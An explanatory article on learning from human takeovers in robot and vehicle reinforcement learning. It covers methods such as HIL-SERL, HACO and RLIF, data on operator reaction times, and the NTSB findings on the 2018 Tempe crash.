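# Human takeovers in robot reinforcement learning: how far operator control can be reduced while training stays safe

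## Training a robot with a person who can take over

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the machine's behaviour to make higher scores more likely. On a physical robot or vehicle, errors can cause real damage. An arm still learning to fit a plug into its socket can bend the pins, and a car still learning to steer can leave the road. One common safeguard is to have a person watch the training, take control when something is about to go wrong, and hand control back afterwards. This is called a takeover, and the person's actions while in control are called corrections.

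*Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) places takeovers between demonstration, where a person has full control, and evaluation, where the person only rates the machine's behaviour and has no control. With takeovers, control passes back and forth between the person and the machine.

Having a person ready to take over protects the robot but takes up that person's time. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, write that current systems depend on a skilled operator who monitors training continuously and repeatedly decides whether the person or the robot should have control. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, calls this "constant vigilance" and argues that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely anyone can train robots this way.

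### The basic terms, with one plug

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used their system, HIL-SERL, to train a robot arm to pick up a loose USB connector, push it into a socket on a computer motherboard and let go. Several later papers build on HIL-SERL or compare their own systems with it.

The state is what the robot observes at one moment. In this system, it consists of images from two wrist cameras and a side camera, the position, speed and contact forces of the tool, and how far the gripper is open. An action is a small movement command for the tool plus an instruction to the gripper to open, close or stay as it is. The robot carries out ten actions a second, and each attempt, called an episode, lasts at most 120 actions. A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action. Here it is a neural network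 that assigns probabilities to a range of movements, so the robot tries slightly different movements in the same state. The policy being trained is called the learner policy, or the learner.

The task reward is a numerical score for doing the job. Luo and colleagues give a positive reward when the plug is in and the gripper has let go, and zero otherwise. An image classifier with 96% accuracy detects whether the robot has succeeded. They also apply a small penalty for needless gripper movements.

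A reward that comes only at the end does not show which of the 120 movements helped. For that the system trains a critic, written Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward that follows action a in state s. After each step from s to a new state s′ with reward r, training pulls the estimate towards

r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action the current policy would choose in s′ and γ is a discount factor, 0.98 in the USB task. If success scores 1, the movement that completes the insertion comes to be worth about 1, the movement before it 0.98, and a movement fifty steps earlier about 0.36. Value spreads backwards from the socket in this way, and training shifts the policy towards the actions to which the critic gives higher values.

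The program stores each step as a transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it. The critic's update depends on what followed action a in state s, regardless of who chose a. Algorithms with this property are called off-policy, and they can learn from data produced by a controller other than the one being trained, including a human operator. On-policy algorithms need fresh data from the current policy. HIL-SERL uses off-policy learning to train from two buffers. One holds 20 to 30 human demonstrations and all later corrections, and the other holds every transition from training, including the corrections. Half of each batch comes from each buffer. *Res-HIL* (2026), a later system for dexterous manipulation, likewise stores every transition in one buffer and copies the takeover transitions into another.

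### From labelling to taking control

The use of takeovers as training data began in imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy an expert and needs no reward. The simplest method records the expert at work and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why this goes wrong in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The recordings contain only the states that a competent expert reaches, so after one mistake the learner is in a state unlike any of them and is more likely to make another. A learner that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. If ε is 1% and T is 100, it could make 100 mistakes, one at every step, whereas the expected number would be one if mistakes didn't compound.

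Ross and colleagues' remedy, a 2011 algorithm called DAgger, collects data in the states the learner itself reaches. The current policy runs, the expert labels each state it visited with the action they would have taken, and the program trains the next policy on these labels and all the earlier ones. Under the paper's assumptions, mistakes then grow in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, provided that the expert could recover quickly from any single wrong action. Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games, a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no damage.

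In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) objected that DAgger leaves a half-trained policy in charge of a car on the road. They also argued that people steer badly when the car does not respond to their steering, which makes the labels worse. In their human-gated version, the expert watches the policy drive, takes control when they judge that the car has entered an unsafe state, and returns control only after steering back to a safe one. The program records the expert's actions only during these recoveries. In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions or road departures over five obstacle layouts, while DAgger's had one of each. Kelly and colleagues warn that so little driving carries limited statistical weight.

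Both ideas are still in use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists expert labelling, requests for help from the robot and human-gated takeover, in which a person decides when to take over, as methods that balance coverage, safety and expert effort differently. HIL-SERL kept human-gated takeover but trained the robot with reinforcement learning instead of having it copy the expert.

### One training step with an overseer

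Suppose the plug is a few millimetres to the left of the socket and the learner proposes to push down. A gate, the rule that decides at each step who has control, accepts or rejects the proposal. In the simplest case the gate is the person's own judgement. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, write the step as an equation for their method HACO, which they tested on simulated cars. With I = 1 for a rejection and I = 0 for acceptance, the executed action is

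a = I·a_human + (1 − I)·a_learner

If the person rejects the proposed push and moves the plug to the right, the push drops out of the sum and the robot moves right. The program then stores the transition, and HACO also stores the rejected proposal and the value of I. Some methods learn from the takeover signal, which is the record of when control passed to the person, even without the person's corrections. Because I is either 0 or 1, only one party determines each action, whereas in shared autonomy both inputs determine it together. A program can also set I, such as a learned overseer that predicts when a takeover is due.

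The equation is an idealisation for a human gate, because nobody can inspect ten proposals a second before they take effect. In HACO, the driver watches the road and takes the wheel when danger looks near. Li and colleagues found a delay between the faulty action and the takeover, so the proposal at the step where I turns to 1 may be a good one. On the plug robot, a person who needs half a second to react lets five actions through before taking over.

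What moves the robot during training is therefore a mixture of learner and overseer, the behaviour policy. Li and colleagues give its formula:

π_b(a|s) = π_learner(a|s)·(1 − I(s, a)) + π_human(a|s)·G(s)

G(s) is the probability that the learner proposes an action the person rejects. Suppose the plug is off to the left, and the learner proposes pushing down with probability 0.5, moving right with probability 0.3 and lifting with probability 0.2. The person rejects only the push and always moves right instead. G(s) is then 0.5, and the behaviour policy moves right with probability 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, lifts with probability 0.2 and never pushes down.

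The buffer contains few examples of what happens after a bad push, because the person keeps preventing it, and off-policy learning cannot supply the missing experience. The success rate during training also reflects the person's help as well as the policy's skill. When Luo and colleagues trained HG-DAgger as a comparison, they noted that frequent takeovers ended in successful attempts, so the training curve probably overstated how well the policy performed on its own. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a study of five manipulation tasks, therefore takes its final success rates from separate runs with no human intervention.

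### Four kinds of human effort

Papers usually report human effort as the human control rate, the share of training steps that the person executes, which they call the intervention rate or the takeover rate. They calculate it in different ways, which can change the result. Luo and colleagues compute the share within each episode and then average over twenty episodes. If one episode has 120 steps, half of them under human control, and another has 40 steps with no takeover, the average of the two shares is 25%, but the person controlled 37.5% of all the steps.

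The number of takeovers is separate from the total time the operator spends in control. Thirty-six seconds of control can be one long takeover or thirty-six brief ones, and each takeover requires the operator to notice a problem, act and return control to the robot.

Monitoring time is the time during which a person must watch and be ready to act, whether or not they do.

People also do work around the training itself. For each task, Luo and colleagues recorded the demonstrations and spent around five minutes collecting about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure for the classifier. In some tasks they also put parts back into a fixture from time to time for a fresh grasp. Someone or something must also return the scene to its starting position after every attempt. For the USB task, their main text seems to describe manual resets, while their list of settings has a scripted one. *Human-in-the-Loop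 Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides human involvement into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and a rate counted over training steps doesn't include what people do outside the learning phase.

A hypothetical example shows how much these quantities can differ. A robot moves for one hour at ten steps a second, taking 36,000 steps over 300 twelve-second attempts. After each attempt, a person spends five seconds resetting the scene. The table compares such an hour early in training with one late in training.

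| | Early hour | Late hour |
|---|---|---|
| Steps under human control | 7,200 (20%) | 360 (1%) |
| Takeovers | 90, averaging 8 seconds | 12, averaging 3 seconds |
| Monitoring time | 60 minutes (100%) | 60 minutes (100%) |
| Resets | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

The operator's control time falls from twelve minutes to 36 seconds, but monitoring time stays the same because nobody knows beforehand which 36 seconds will need a person. To leave the room, the operator would need either a warning early enough to get back in time or an automatic controller that can be trusted to keep the robot safe while they are away.

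Real experiments show the same gap between control time and monitoring time. HACO's human driver controlled 8,316 of 30,000 steps (28%), or roughly fourteen minutes of a fifty-minute session, but kept their hands on the wheel throughout. In Kelly and colleagues' experiment, an expert took over through an auxiliary steering wheel while a second person, the safety driver, monitored the car at all times. Lin and colleagues let automatic controllers do most of the correcting and report a human control rate of 0.77% averaged over five tasks, against 54.03% for HIL-SERL on the same robot. However, they keep human takeover as an external safety override, which works only while someone is in a position to use it, and the 0.77% does not measure monitoring time. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a dilemma in which continuous human monitoring limits scale, but without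 it there is no dependable response to unfamiliar kinds of failure.

### Training violations

A training violation is a collision, damage or other forbidden outcome that occurs while the machine is still learning. An unsuccessful attempt is not necessarily a violation. If a robot misses a socket with a plug and touches nothing, the attempt takes twelve seconds and still adds useful data. Test-time violations occur after the person has gone, when the finished policy acts alone. HACO's simulated driving experiments show that violations in training and at test time can be only weakly related. One of the methods compared was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, which trained with a penalty for collisions and no human overseer.

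| Method | Steps of training data | Collisions in all of training | Collisions per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |
| SAC with collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.73 | 82% |

In its single trial, HG-DAgger trained fairly safely but produced a policy that almost never reached its destination. SAC ended up about as safe and capable as HACO, after roughly ninety times as many collisions during training.

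Much of that ninetyfold difference arises because SAC needed 33 times as many training steps as HACO. Per thousand steps, HACO had one collision and SAC had 2.8. These rates probably understate how much the person reduced collisions, because SAC's average includes long stretches of driving by an already competent policy, while HACO's covers only the early period. Even so, with an attentive person at the wheel, HACO had thirty collisions in under an hour in the simulator, more than a real car could withstand.

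Evidence from physical robots is often less exact. Luo and colleagues had a robot assemble a computer, and they infer from the computer starting up afterwards that training did not damage the delicate motherboard parts. For tasks involving contact, they had a safeguard in addition to the operator, a low-level controller that limited the commands reaching the arm, whether those came from the operator or the learned policy.

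## When and how people take over

Any method that learns from takeovers relies on assumptions about why the operator took over and how good the corrections were. Researchers often test such methods on simulated operators, programs that take over according to a fixed rule. One such rule triggers a takeover when the gap between the robot's current action and a better one is large. Some learning methods treat corrections as near-expert actions for the robot to copy. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked both assumptions against what people did.

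### Eight operators and a simulated robot

Eight people who already knew how to operate a robot remotely each supervised a robot learning three simulated manipulation tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 transitions, of which roughly 40,000 were corrections. Participants watched the workspace and a close-up of the gripper on a screen, and they could take control at any time with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moved, opened and closed the gripper.

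Teegavarapu and colleagues judged the takeovers by training a separate reference policy for each task. The policy's critic, Q\*(s, a), estimates the value of taking action a in state s and then following the reference policy, while V\*(s) is the value of following that policy from s. With d steps left and discount factor γ, V\* is about γ^d, so it mostly reflects how close the robot is to finishing.

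People reacted to a robot that had stopped getting closer to the goal, or was moving away from it, rather than to a single bad action. For every participant and every task, progress over the last k steps, V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}), was lower before takeovers than at other times. The robot's actions, as measured by Q\*, were almost as good in the states where people took over as in the states where they didn't.

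The corrections were less expert than many methods assume. The human action had a higher Q\* than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated the number of steps remaining after each human action and divided it by the number remaining after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations. 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than when they began.

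These figures may make the operators look worse than they were. The ratio exaggerates small errors near the goal, since an action that adds two steps triples the remaining time when one step is left but increases it by only 2% when a hundred are left. Q\* also scores each human action as if the reference policy took over afterwards, but the operator usually meant to continue by hand, so the first step of a sensible detour can score badly. The tasks also have more than one solution, so an operator may steer towards grasping an object from the right when the reference policy has learned to grasp it from the left. Teegavarapu and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between the corrections and the final trained policies. They conclude that corrections are better used as hints about where to explore than as actions to copy, and they built their learning algorithm, Q-OIL, on that idea.

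The sample is small, since all 200,000 transitions came from eight people and are not independent observations. The pattern held for all eight, which is somewhat reassuring. A bigger concern is that the study's protocol had participants step in when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If the instructions told them to watch for slow progress, it's not surprising that slow progress preceded their takeovers. Also, nothing in the simulation could break. Someone supervising a real arm next to a fragile part might take over much earlier, while progress still looks good, because the arm is moving too fast.

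### A model of takeover timing

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding about progress into a rule for simulated operators:

P(takeover at step t) = α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

The parameter k sets how far back the rule measures progress, and δ is the threshold for poor progress. The probability of a takeover is α when progress is below δ and β otherwise. The values k = 9 and δ = −0.158 fit the human data best.

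Because the threshold is negative, the fitted model responds mainly to setbacks, although the paper describes it as detecting stalled progress. For a robot 60 steps from success, with γ = 0.99, V\* is about 0.55. Nine good steps raise V\* to 0.60. If the robot instead hovers in place for nine steps, V\* doesn't change, and a change of zero is still above the threshold. If it drops the object and is now 95 steps from success, V\* falls to 0.38, a change of about −0.16, which is below the threshold.

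The model predicts individual takeovers only roughly. On held-out human data, it flagged 61% of takeover steps, but only 17.5% of its flags were correct. The rule based on single bad actions flagged 45% of takeover steps, with 11% of its flags correct, and random guessing scored 8% on both measures. The paper uses "held-out" both for the data that set k and δ and for the data in this test, so the two may overlap and the model's scores may be somewhat too high.

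A simulated operator can still be useful for comparing learning methods if it produces the same ranking as human operators. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by having four participants supervise six methods on two simulated tasks, 48 runs in all, and ranking the methods by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with three simulated operators, whose corrections came from a half-trained policy that succeeded 50–70% of the time. The progress-based operator reproduced the human ranking exactly. The other two did not. HIL-SERL did better with random takeovers, and HG-DAgger did better when takeovers followed single bad actions.

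Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be pure luck. But the human ranking came from four people, two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL, and matching ranks don't show how large the differences were. There is stronger support for the conclusion that a method's apparent advantage can depend on the simulated operator its developers chose. The model also needs V\*, which researchers have only once they can already solve the task, so it can stand in for an operator in simulation but can't be used to tell a real operator when a new robot will need help.

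### Reaction delay and accidents that are already settled

A person supervising a real machine must also act in time. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and the operator needs one second to notice an obstacle and brake. At speed v, with delay t and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a)

With hard braking at 9 m/s², the vehicle travels 10 metres before the brakes act and another 5.6 metres while braking, 15.6 metres in all. It can therefore stop before hitting an obstacle that appears 20 metres ahead. If the obstacle appears at 12 metres, the vehicle hits it at 8 m/s, having lost only a fifth of its speed. An automatic brake with no delay would have stopped the vehicle within those 12 metres. If the obstacle appears at 5 metres, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, even with no delay.

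Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call an accident locally avoidable if a change of course just before it would prevent it. They had people oversee programs learning to play Atari games. In the table-tennis game Pong, they made the bottom of the screen off limits, and the overseer could keep the paddle out by moving it up at the last moment. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Their experiments used only locally avoidable accidents, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

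In the driving example, the operator can't stop the vehicle before the obstacle at 12 metres because the vehicle had already chosen too high a speed, which didn't look like a mistake at the time. At 7 m/s, the same operator with the same delay would have stopped it in 9.7 metres. A robot arm can create the same problem by lifting a glass with a loose grip. Once the glass slips, no correction will catch it, so the operator needed to take over several seconds earlier, when nothing seemed wrong. An operator who waits for visible danger can prevent only locally avoidable accidents. Preventing the others requires either an operator who understands the task well enough to recognise the early mistake, or limits on speed and force that apply all the time.

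Saunders and colleagues also slowed the games down while the person was overseeing them. They note that human oversight works only if events happen slowly enough for someone to intervene, which rules out inherently fast tasks. A robot arm can often move more slowly during training, though it then makes fewer attempts per hour. A car in traffic has much less freedom to slow down.

### Measured takeover times

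Road-vehicle research has measured how long people take to resume control from automation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gives the broadest estimate, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the warning or the critical event to the driver's first intervention. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, with condition means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest mean came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

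That range partly reflects how much time drivers had to respond. In studies that compared short and long warnings, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long ones. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. In experiments with partial automation, where the driver has to keep watching the road, the mean takeover time was 2.14 seconds. These experiments most closely match the situation of a robot operator, who is also supposed to be watching.

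*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a newer review, covers 100 articles but makes no new pooled estimate, and it takes its average takeover time from Zhang and colleagues. It adds a comparison with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. These took 1.14 seconds on average, and the means for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Nearly all the experiments in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used simulators, and in most conditions participants were doing something else when they had to take over, which may explain much of the difference.

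The table applies these averages to the vehicle in the example, at 10 m/s with the same brakes.

| Basis for the delay | Delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cars, average (Liang and colleagues) | 1.14 s | 11.4 m | 17.0 m |
| Partial automation, average (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.14 s | 21.4 m | 27.0 m |
| All conditions, average (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.72 s | 27.2 m | 32.8 m |
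| Slowest manufacturer's average (Liang and colleagues) | 3.10 s | 31.0 m | 36.6 m |

A safety margin based on the average takeover time would be too small. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the mean. Zhang and colleagues warn that collision risk depends on these slow responses, and that studies left out people who never responded.

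People can also take over quickly but respond badly. In preliminary results from *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, more than three-quarters of drivers steered and accelerated instead of braking after the automation failed. A third of those drivers later believed they had braked. The study suggests capping the speed of automated vehicles that rely on a human as backup, which would also make more accidents locally avoidable.

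### The safety operator in the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Much like a person overseeing a robot in training, the car's safety operator was supposed to watch an unfinished system, with hands and feet close to the controls, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

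The system had been driving for about 19 minutes when, 5.6 seconds before impact, its sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. It variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but did not brake. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to leave such emergencies to the operator.

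The car's operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the car hit the pedestrian and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop, so she looked up too late to avoid the collision by braking.

An attentive operator would probably have saved the pedestrian, but the margin was small. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and respond. The lower figure applies if the operator noticed her only after the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, which would have left 1.9 seconds to start braking. The real-car average of 1.14 seconds would have been fast enough. The simulator average of 2.14 seconds for partial automation would have been slightly too slow to stop the car in time, but braking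 then would still have made the impact much less severe.

The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had contributed in several ways:

- About five months earlier, the company had gone from two operators per car to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second pair of eyes.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.
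- Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference, without fully replacing what they did.

The website Visual Expert argues that too much weight was placed on the operator, because even short sessions of watching a highly automated vehicle reduce vigilance. The NTSB accepted this but still named her inattention as the probable cause, which the website calls surprising. Watching a programme for the whole trip is much more than a lapse in concentration, but the objection still matters for designing a training setup. If attention predictably fades, a system that depends on it will sometimes fail even when the operator follows the rules.

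When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept the factory-fitted braking active. The first two changes increased the human work needed to supervise each car.

### Whether rarer takeovers make operators less reliable

As a robot improves, its operator has less to do. In the earlier example of a training hour, takeovers fell from 90 to 12, so the average time between them grew from 40 seconds to five minutes. The number of accidents depends on how often danger arises and how often the operator misses it. Suppose every takeover answered a real danger. If the operator misses 2% of 90 dangers, about 1.8 accidents occur. If fewer interruptions make the operator miss 15% of 12 dangers, the number of accidents is the same, and the robot's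 improvement has made training no safer.

Operators will probably become somewhat less attentive when a robot rarely fails. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. It calls the resulting lack of monitoring "automation complacency" and cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. The effect tends to be smaller when the monitoring task is simple.

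The evidence that infrequent takeovers make people slower is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. An operator who hasn't intervened for an hour has less recent practice and less reason to expect trouble. But these experiments compared takeovers close together and did not measure how quickly the benefit of practice wears off. A person who has not been steering, whom human-factors researchers call "out of the loop," must also work out what is happening before choosing a response.

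How far the driving evidence applies to robot training depends on the machine. It is fairly direct for vehicles that learn on real roads, although Tempe is a single crash with an extremely distracted operator and can't show how often attentive operators fail. A tabletop arm travels a shorter distance in two seconds than a car does, and its operator can often stop it without creating a new danger. But many driving experiments gave people an explicit warning, which shortened takeover times by about 0.6 seconds on average, while an operator watching a robot learn usually has to notice the problem unaided.

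The Q-OIL study cannot show whether robot operators become less vigilant over time. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded when people took over but reported no reaction times, and their runs averaged about 8,300 steps, which would last about 14 minutes at the USB task's rate of ten steps a second. Measuring a decline in vigilance would require much longer sessions with a nearly finished policy, in which the robot made a few dangerous mistakes without warning.

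## Learning from takeovers without a task reward

HIL-SERL could reward its robot because a classifier can recognise a plug in a socket. Good driving is harder to score because it includes yielding, overtaking and emergency stops, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of reinforcement learning experts in which 92% reported designing rewards by trial and error and 89% thought their own reward was suboptimal.

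A person who supervises training already judges the robot's behaviour by taking over or letting it continue. Several methods use that judgement as the training signal in place of a task reward. The simplest uses only the fact that a takeover ended the attempt. Others also treat the absence of a takeover as approval, or assume that the person's correction was better than the action the robot proposed. Stronger assumptions let a method learn more from each takeover, but also make it depend more on the person being right.

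### Distance driven before a takeover

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a two-seat electric car to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. At each step the learner received a reward equal to the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over. The learner therefore maximised

E[ v₀ + γ·v₁ + γ²·v₂ + … + γ^T·v_T ]

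where v_t is the speed at step t and T is the last step before the takeover. Without the discount factor γ, this sum is proportional to the distance driven. Kendall and colleagues set γ to 0.9. At a constant speed v, a state is then worth 10v if no takeover ever comes, 4.1v if one comes after five steps and only v if it comes after one. A takeover more than about 22 steps away lowers the value by less than 10%, so the value mostly reflects whether a takeover is close.

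Speed is a simple task reward, but the learner got all its information about staying in the lane from the takeovers. It had no map and no measurement of its position on the road. It learned nothing from the driver's corrections, which only returned the car to the centre of the lane for the next episode.

When a separate network compressed the camera images, the car learned to drive the whole route without a takeover in 11 episodes, or 15 minutes. Learning directly from the images took 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and the driver still had to take over once on the route. A car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers. These are the best results for each version, measured on the training road. Episodes also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

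A takeover is a useful signal only if the driver took over because of the car's behaviour. Kendall and colleagues gave the driver an "undo" command to discard an episode that ended for another reason, such as someone else needing the road. They also point out that the signal weakens as the car improves, because takeovers become rare.

### The absence of a takeover as approval

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also use the steps at which nothing happens. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that the learner's behaviour is good enough whenever the expert leaves it alone. A takeover shows that the current state is bad, and the correction shows a nearly optimal way back to a good one. EIL turns these assumptions into constraints on the critic. If higher values are better and B is the value that counts as good enough, the constraints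 are:

- Q(s, a) ≥ B for actions that the expert allowed
- Q(s, a) < B for actions that led to a takeover
- Q(s, a_human) > Q(s, a) during a takeover, for every other action a

The learner only has to stay in the region where the expert sees no need to act, which takes much less data than finding the best action everywhere. In driving tests in simulation and on a real robot, EIL learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute, though the expert had to watch for longer. Spencer and colleagues say that letting the expert choose when to take over reduces the burden of staying alert but doesn't eliminate it.

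Applying the constraints requires deciding when the bad actions began. If a car skids off the track, the expert may have allowed several bad actions before taking over. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, criticise EIL for needing a carefully tuned setting to separate these actions from the acceptable ones.

Treating inaction as approval also makes the training data depend on the operator's attention. At ten steps a second, an operator who looks at a phone for five seconds approves 50 actions without seeing them. During those five seconds the robot is unprotected, and it learns that whatever it did was acceptable.

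### RLIF and the penalty before a takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) make a weaker assumption about the corrections in *RLIF*. They argue that people often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is responding to a real danger, but a car that copies the driver will only learn to brake late, when it would do better to avoid the situation.

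Their method gives a reward of −1 to the transition just before a takeover and 0 to every other transition. The learner then maximises

E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

with an ordinary off-policy algorithm. The corrections go into the replay buffer too, but the learner has no instruction to copy them.

Suppose a car is drifting towards the right-hand edge of the road. An action is a pair of numbers, steering (positive is right) and acceleration (negative is braking). In state s₁ the learner chooses a_learner = (0.6, 0.8), which takes the car closer to the edge, to state s₂. There the learner proposes the same action again, but the driver takes over and applies a_human = (−0.8, −0.6), steering left and braking, and the car reaches s₃.

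RLIF gives −1 to the transition from s₁ to s₂ and 0 to the one from s₂ to s₃. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the critic currently values the policy's next action at −0.5 in s₂ and −0.2 in s₃. The new targets are

- for Q(s₁, a_learner): −1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −1.45
- for Q(s₂, a_human): 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18

If another action in s₁ has a value of −0.3, the policy will shift towards it. The penalty also spreads to earlier actions. Until the policy changes, the action that brought the car to s₁ has a target of 0.9 × (−1.45), or about −1.31, so the learner comes to avoid approaching the edge. The driver's action has a better value because of where it led, and it would lose that advantage if it led to another takeover.

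This backward spread partly compensates for slow reactions. If the driver responds five steps late, the full penalty falls on an action that may have been harmless, but the faulty action five steps earlier still receives 59% of it (0.9⁵).

Luo and colleagues analyse how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. They describe the overseer by two policies. One, with value V_exp, represents how well the person can steer. The other, with value V_ref, represents the standard by which they judge the learner. The shortfall is at most

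min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δ·ε/(1 − γ)

where V\* is the best possible value, δ is how much worse than the person's own action the learner's must be to trigger a takeover, and ε measures how often the learner's actions differ from those of the two policies. For DAgger, the corresponding bound uses only V\* − V_exp. Suppose the best possible score is 100, and the person judges like a driver who scores 95 but steers like one who scores 40. If the last term is 10, RLIF's policy can fall at most 15 points short, while the bound for DAgger is 70. The analysis assumes that the person would never take over from either of these two policies.

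Simulations supported this. With an overseer whose own policy scored about 15% of the reference score on a hopping-robot task, RLIF reached 108% and HG-DAgger 25%. However, the overseer was a program that took over when a separate, much better critic rated the overseer's action well above the learner's, so the takeover signal carried much information about the task reward. When takeovers came at random, RLIF's score with the same overseer fell to 75%, and on a walking task with a weak overseer it fell from 103% to 19%. Human takeovers seem to fall somewhere between random and critic-triggered ones, since participants in the Q-OIL study responded more to lost progress than to single bad actions.

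RLIF also worked with a human operator. Using camera images, a robot arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded in every test after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets and pauses. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded in 95% of tests after seven rounds. Cloth unfolding suits this approach because it is hard to write a program that scores how well a cloth is unfolded, but a person can immediately see when the robot is pulling it the wrong way.

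### HACO and the value of corrections

HACO, the method from the driving experiment described earlier, treats the correction as better than the action it replaced. It trains the policy to choose actions that maximise

Q(s, a) − α·log π(a|s) − Q_int(s, a)

Q is a proxy value, a critic that represents the person's preferences without using a task reward. The middle term is an entropy bonus, weighted by α, which rewards the policy for varied choices so that the car explores the behaviour the person allows. Q_int estimates the future penalty for takeovers.

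The proxy value comes from minimising

(y − Q(s, a_executed))² + I·(Q(s, a_learner) − Q(s, a_human))

with y = γ·(Q(s′, a′) − α·log π(a′|s′)). The first part is the usual critic update with the reward left out and the entropy bonus added. The second applies only when the person is in control (I = 1), and it raises the value of the person's action relative to the rejected proposal.

In the example, HACO learns from the transition from s₂ to s₃ and stores the rejected proposal with it. Suppose the critic currently gives the proposal a value of 0.4 and the driver's action a value of 0.3. The next action, in s₃, has a value of 0.5 and an entropy bonus of 0.1, so y = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the two values could move independently, one update with a step size of 0.1 would change them as follows:

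- Q(s₂, a_human): 0.3 + 0.1 × (2 × 0.24 + 1) = 0.448
- Q(s₂, a_learner): 0.4 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.3

The critic now prefers the driver's action, although no reward has told it that leaving the road is bad.

HACO calculates the takeover cost as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the learner's action and the driver's, so it ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. Both actions in the example have length 1, so the cosine is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.96 and the cost is 1.96. If the driver had reacted late, when the learner was already proposing to steer left and brake, say (−0.6, −0.8), the cost would have been only 0.04. HACO applies this cost once, at the start of the takeover. In single runs with a constant cost or no cost, the finished policy never reached its destination.

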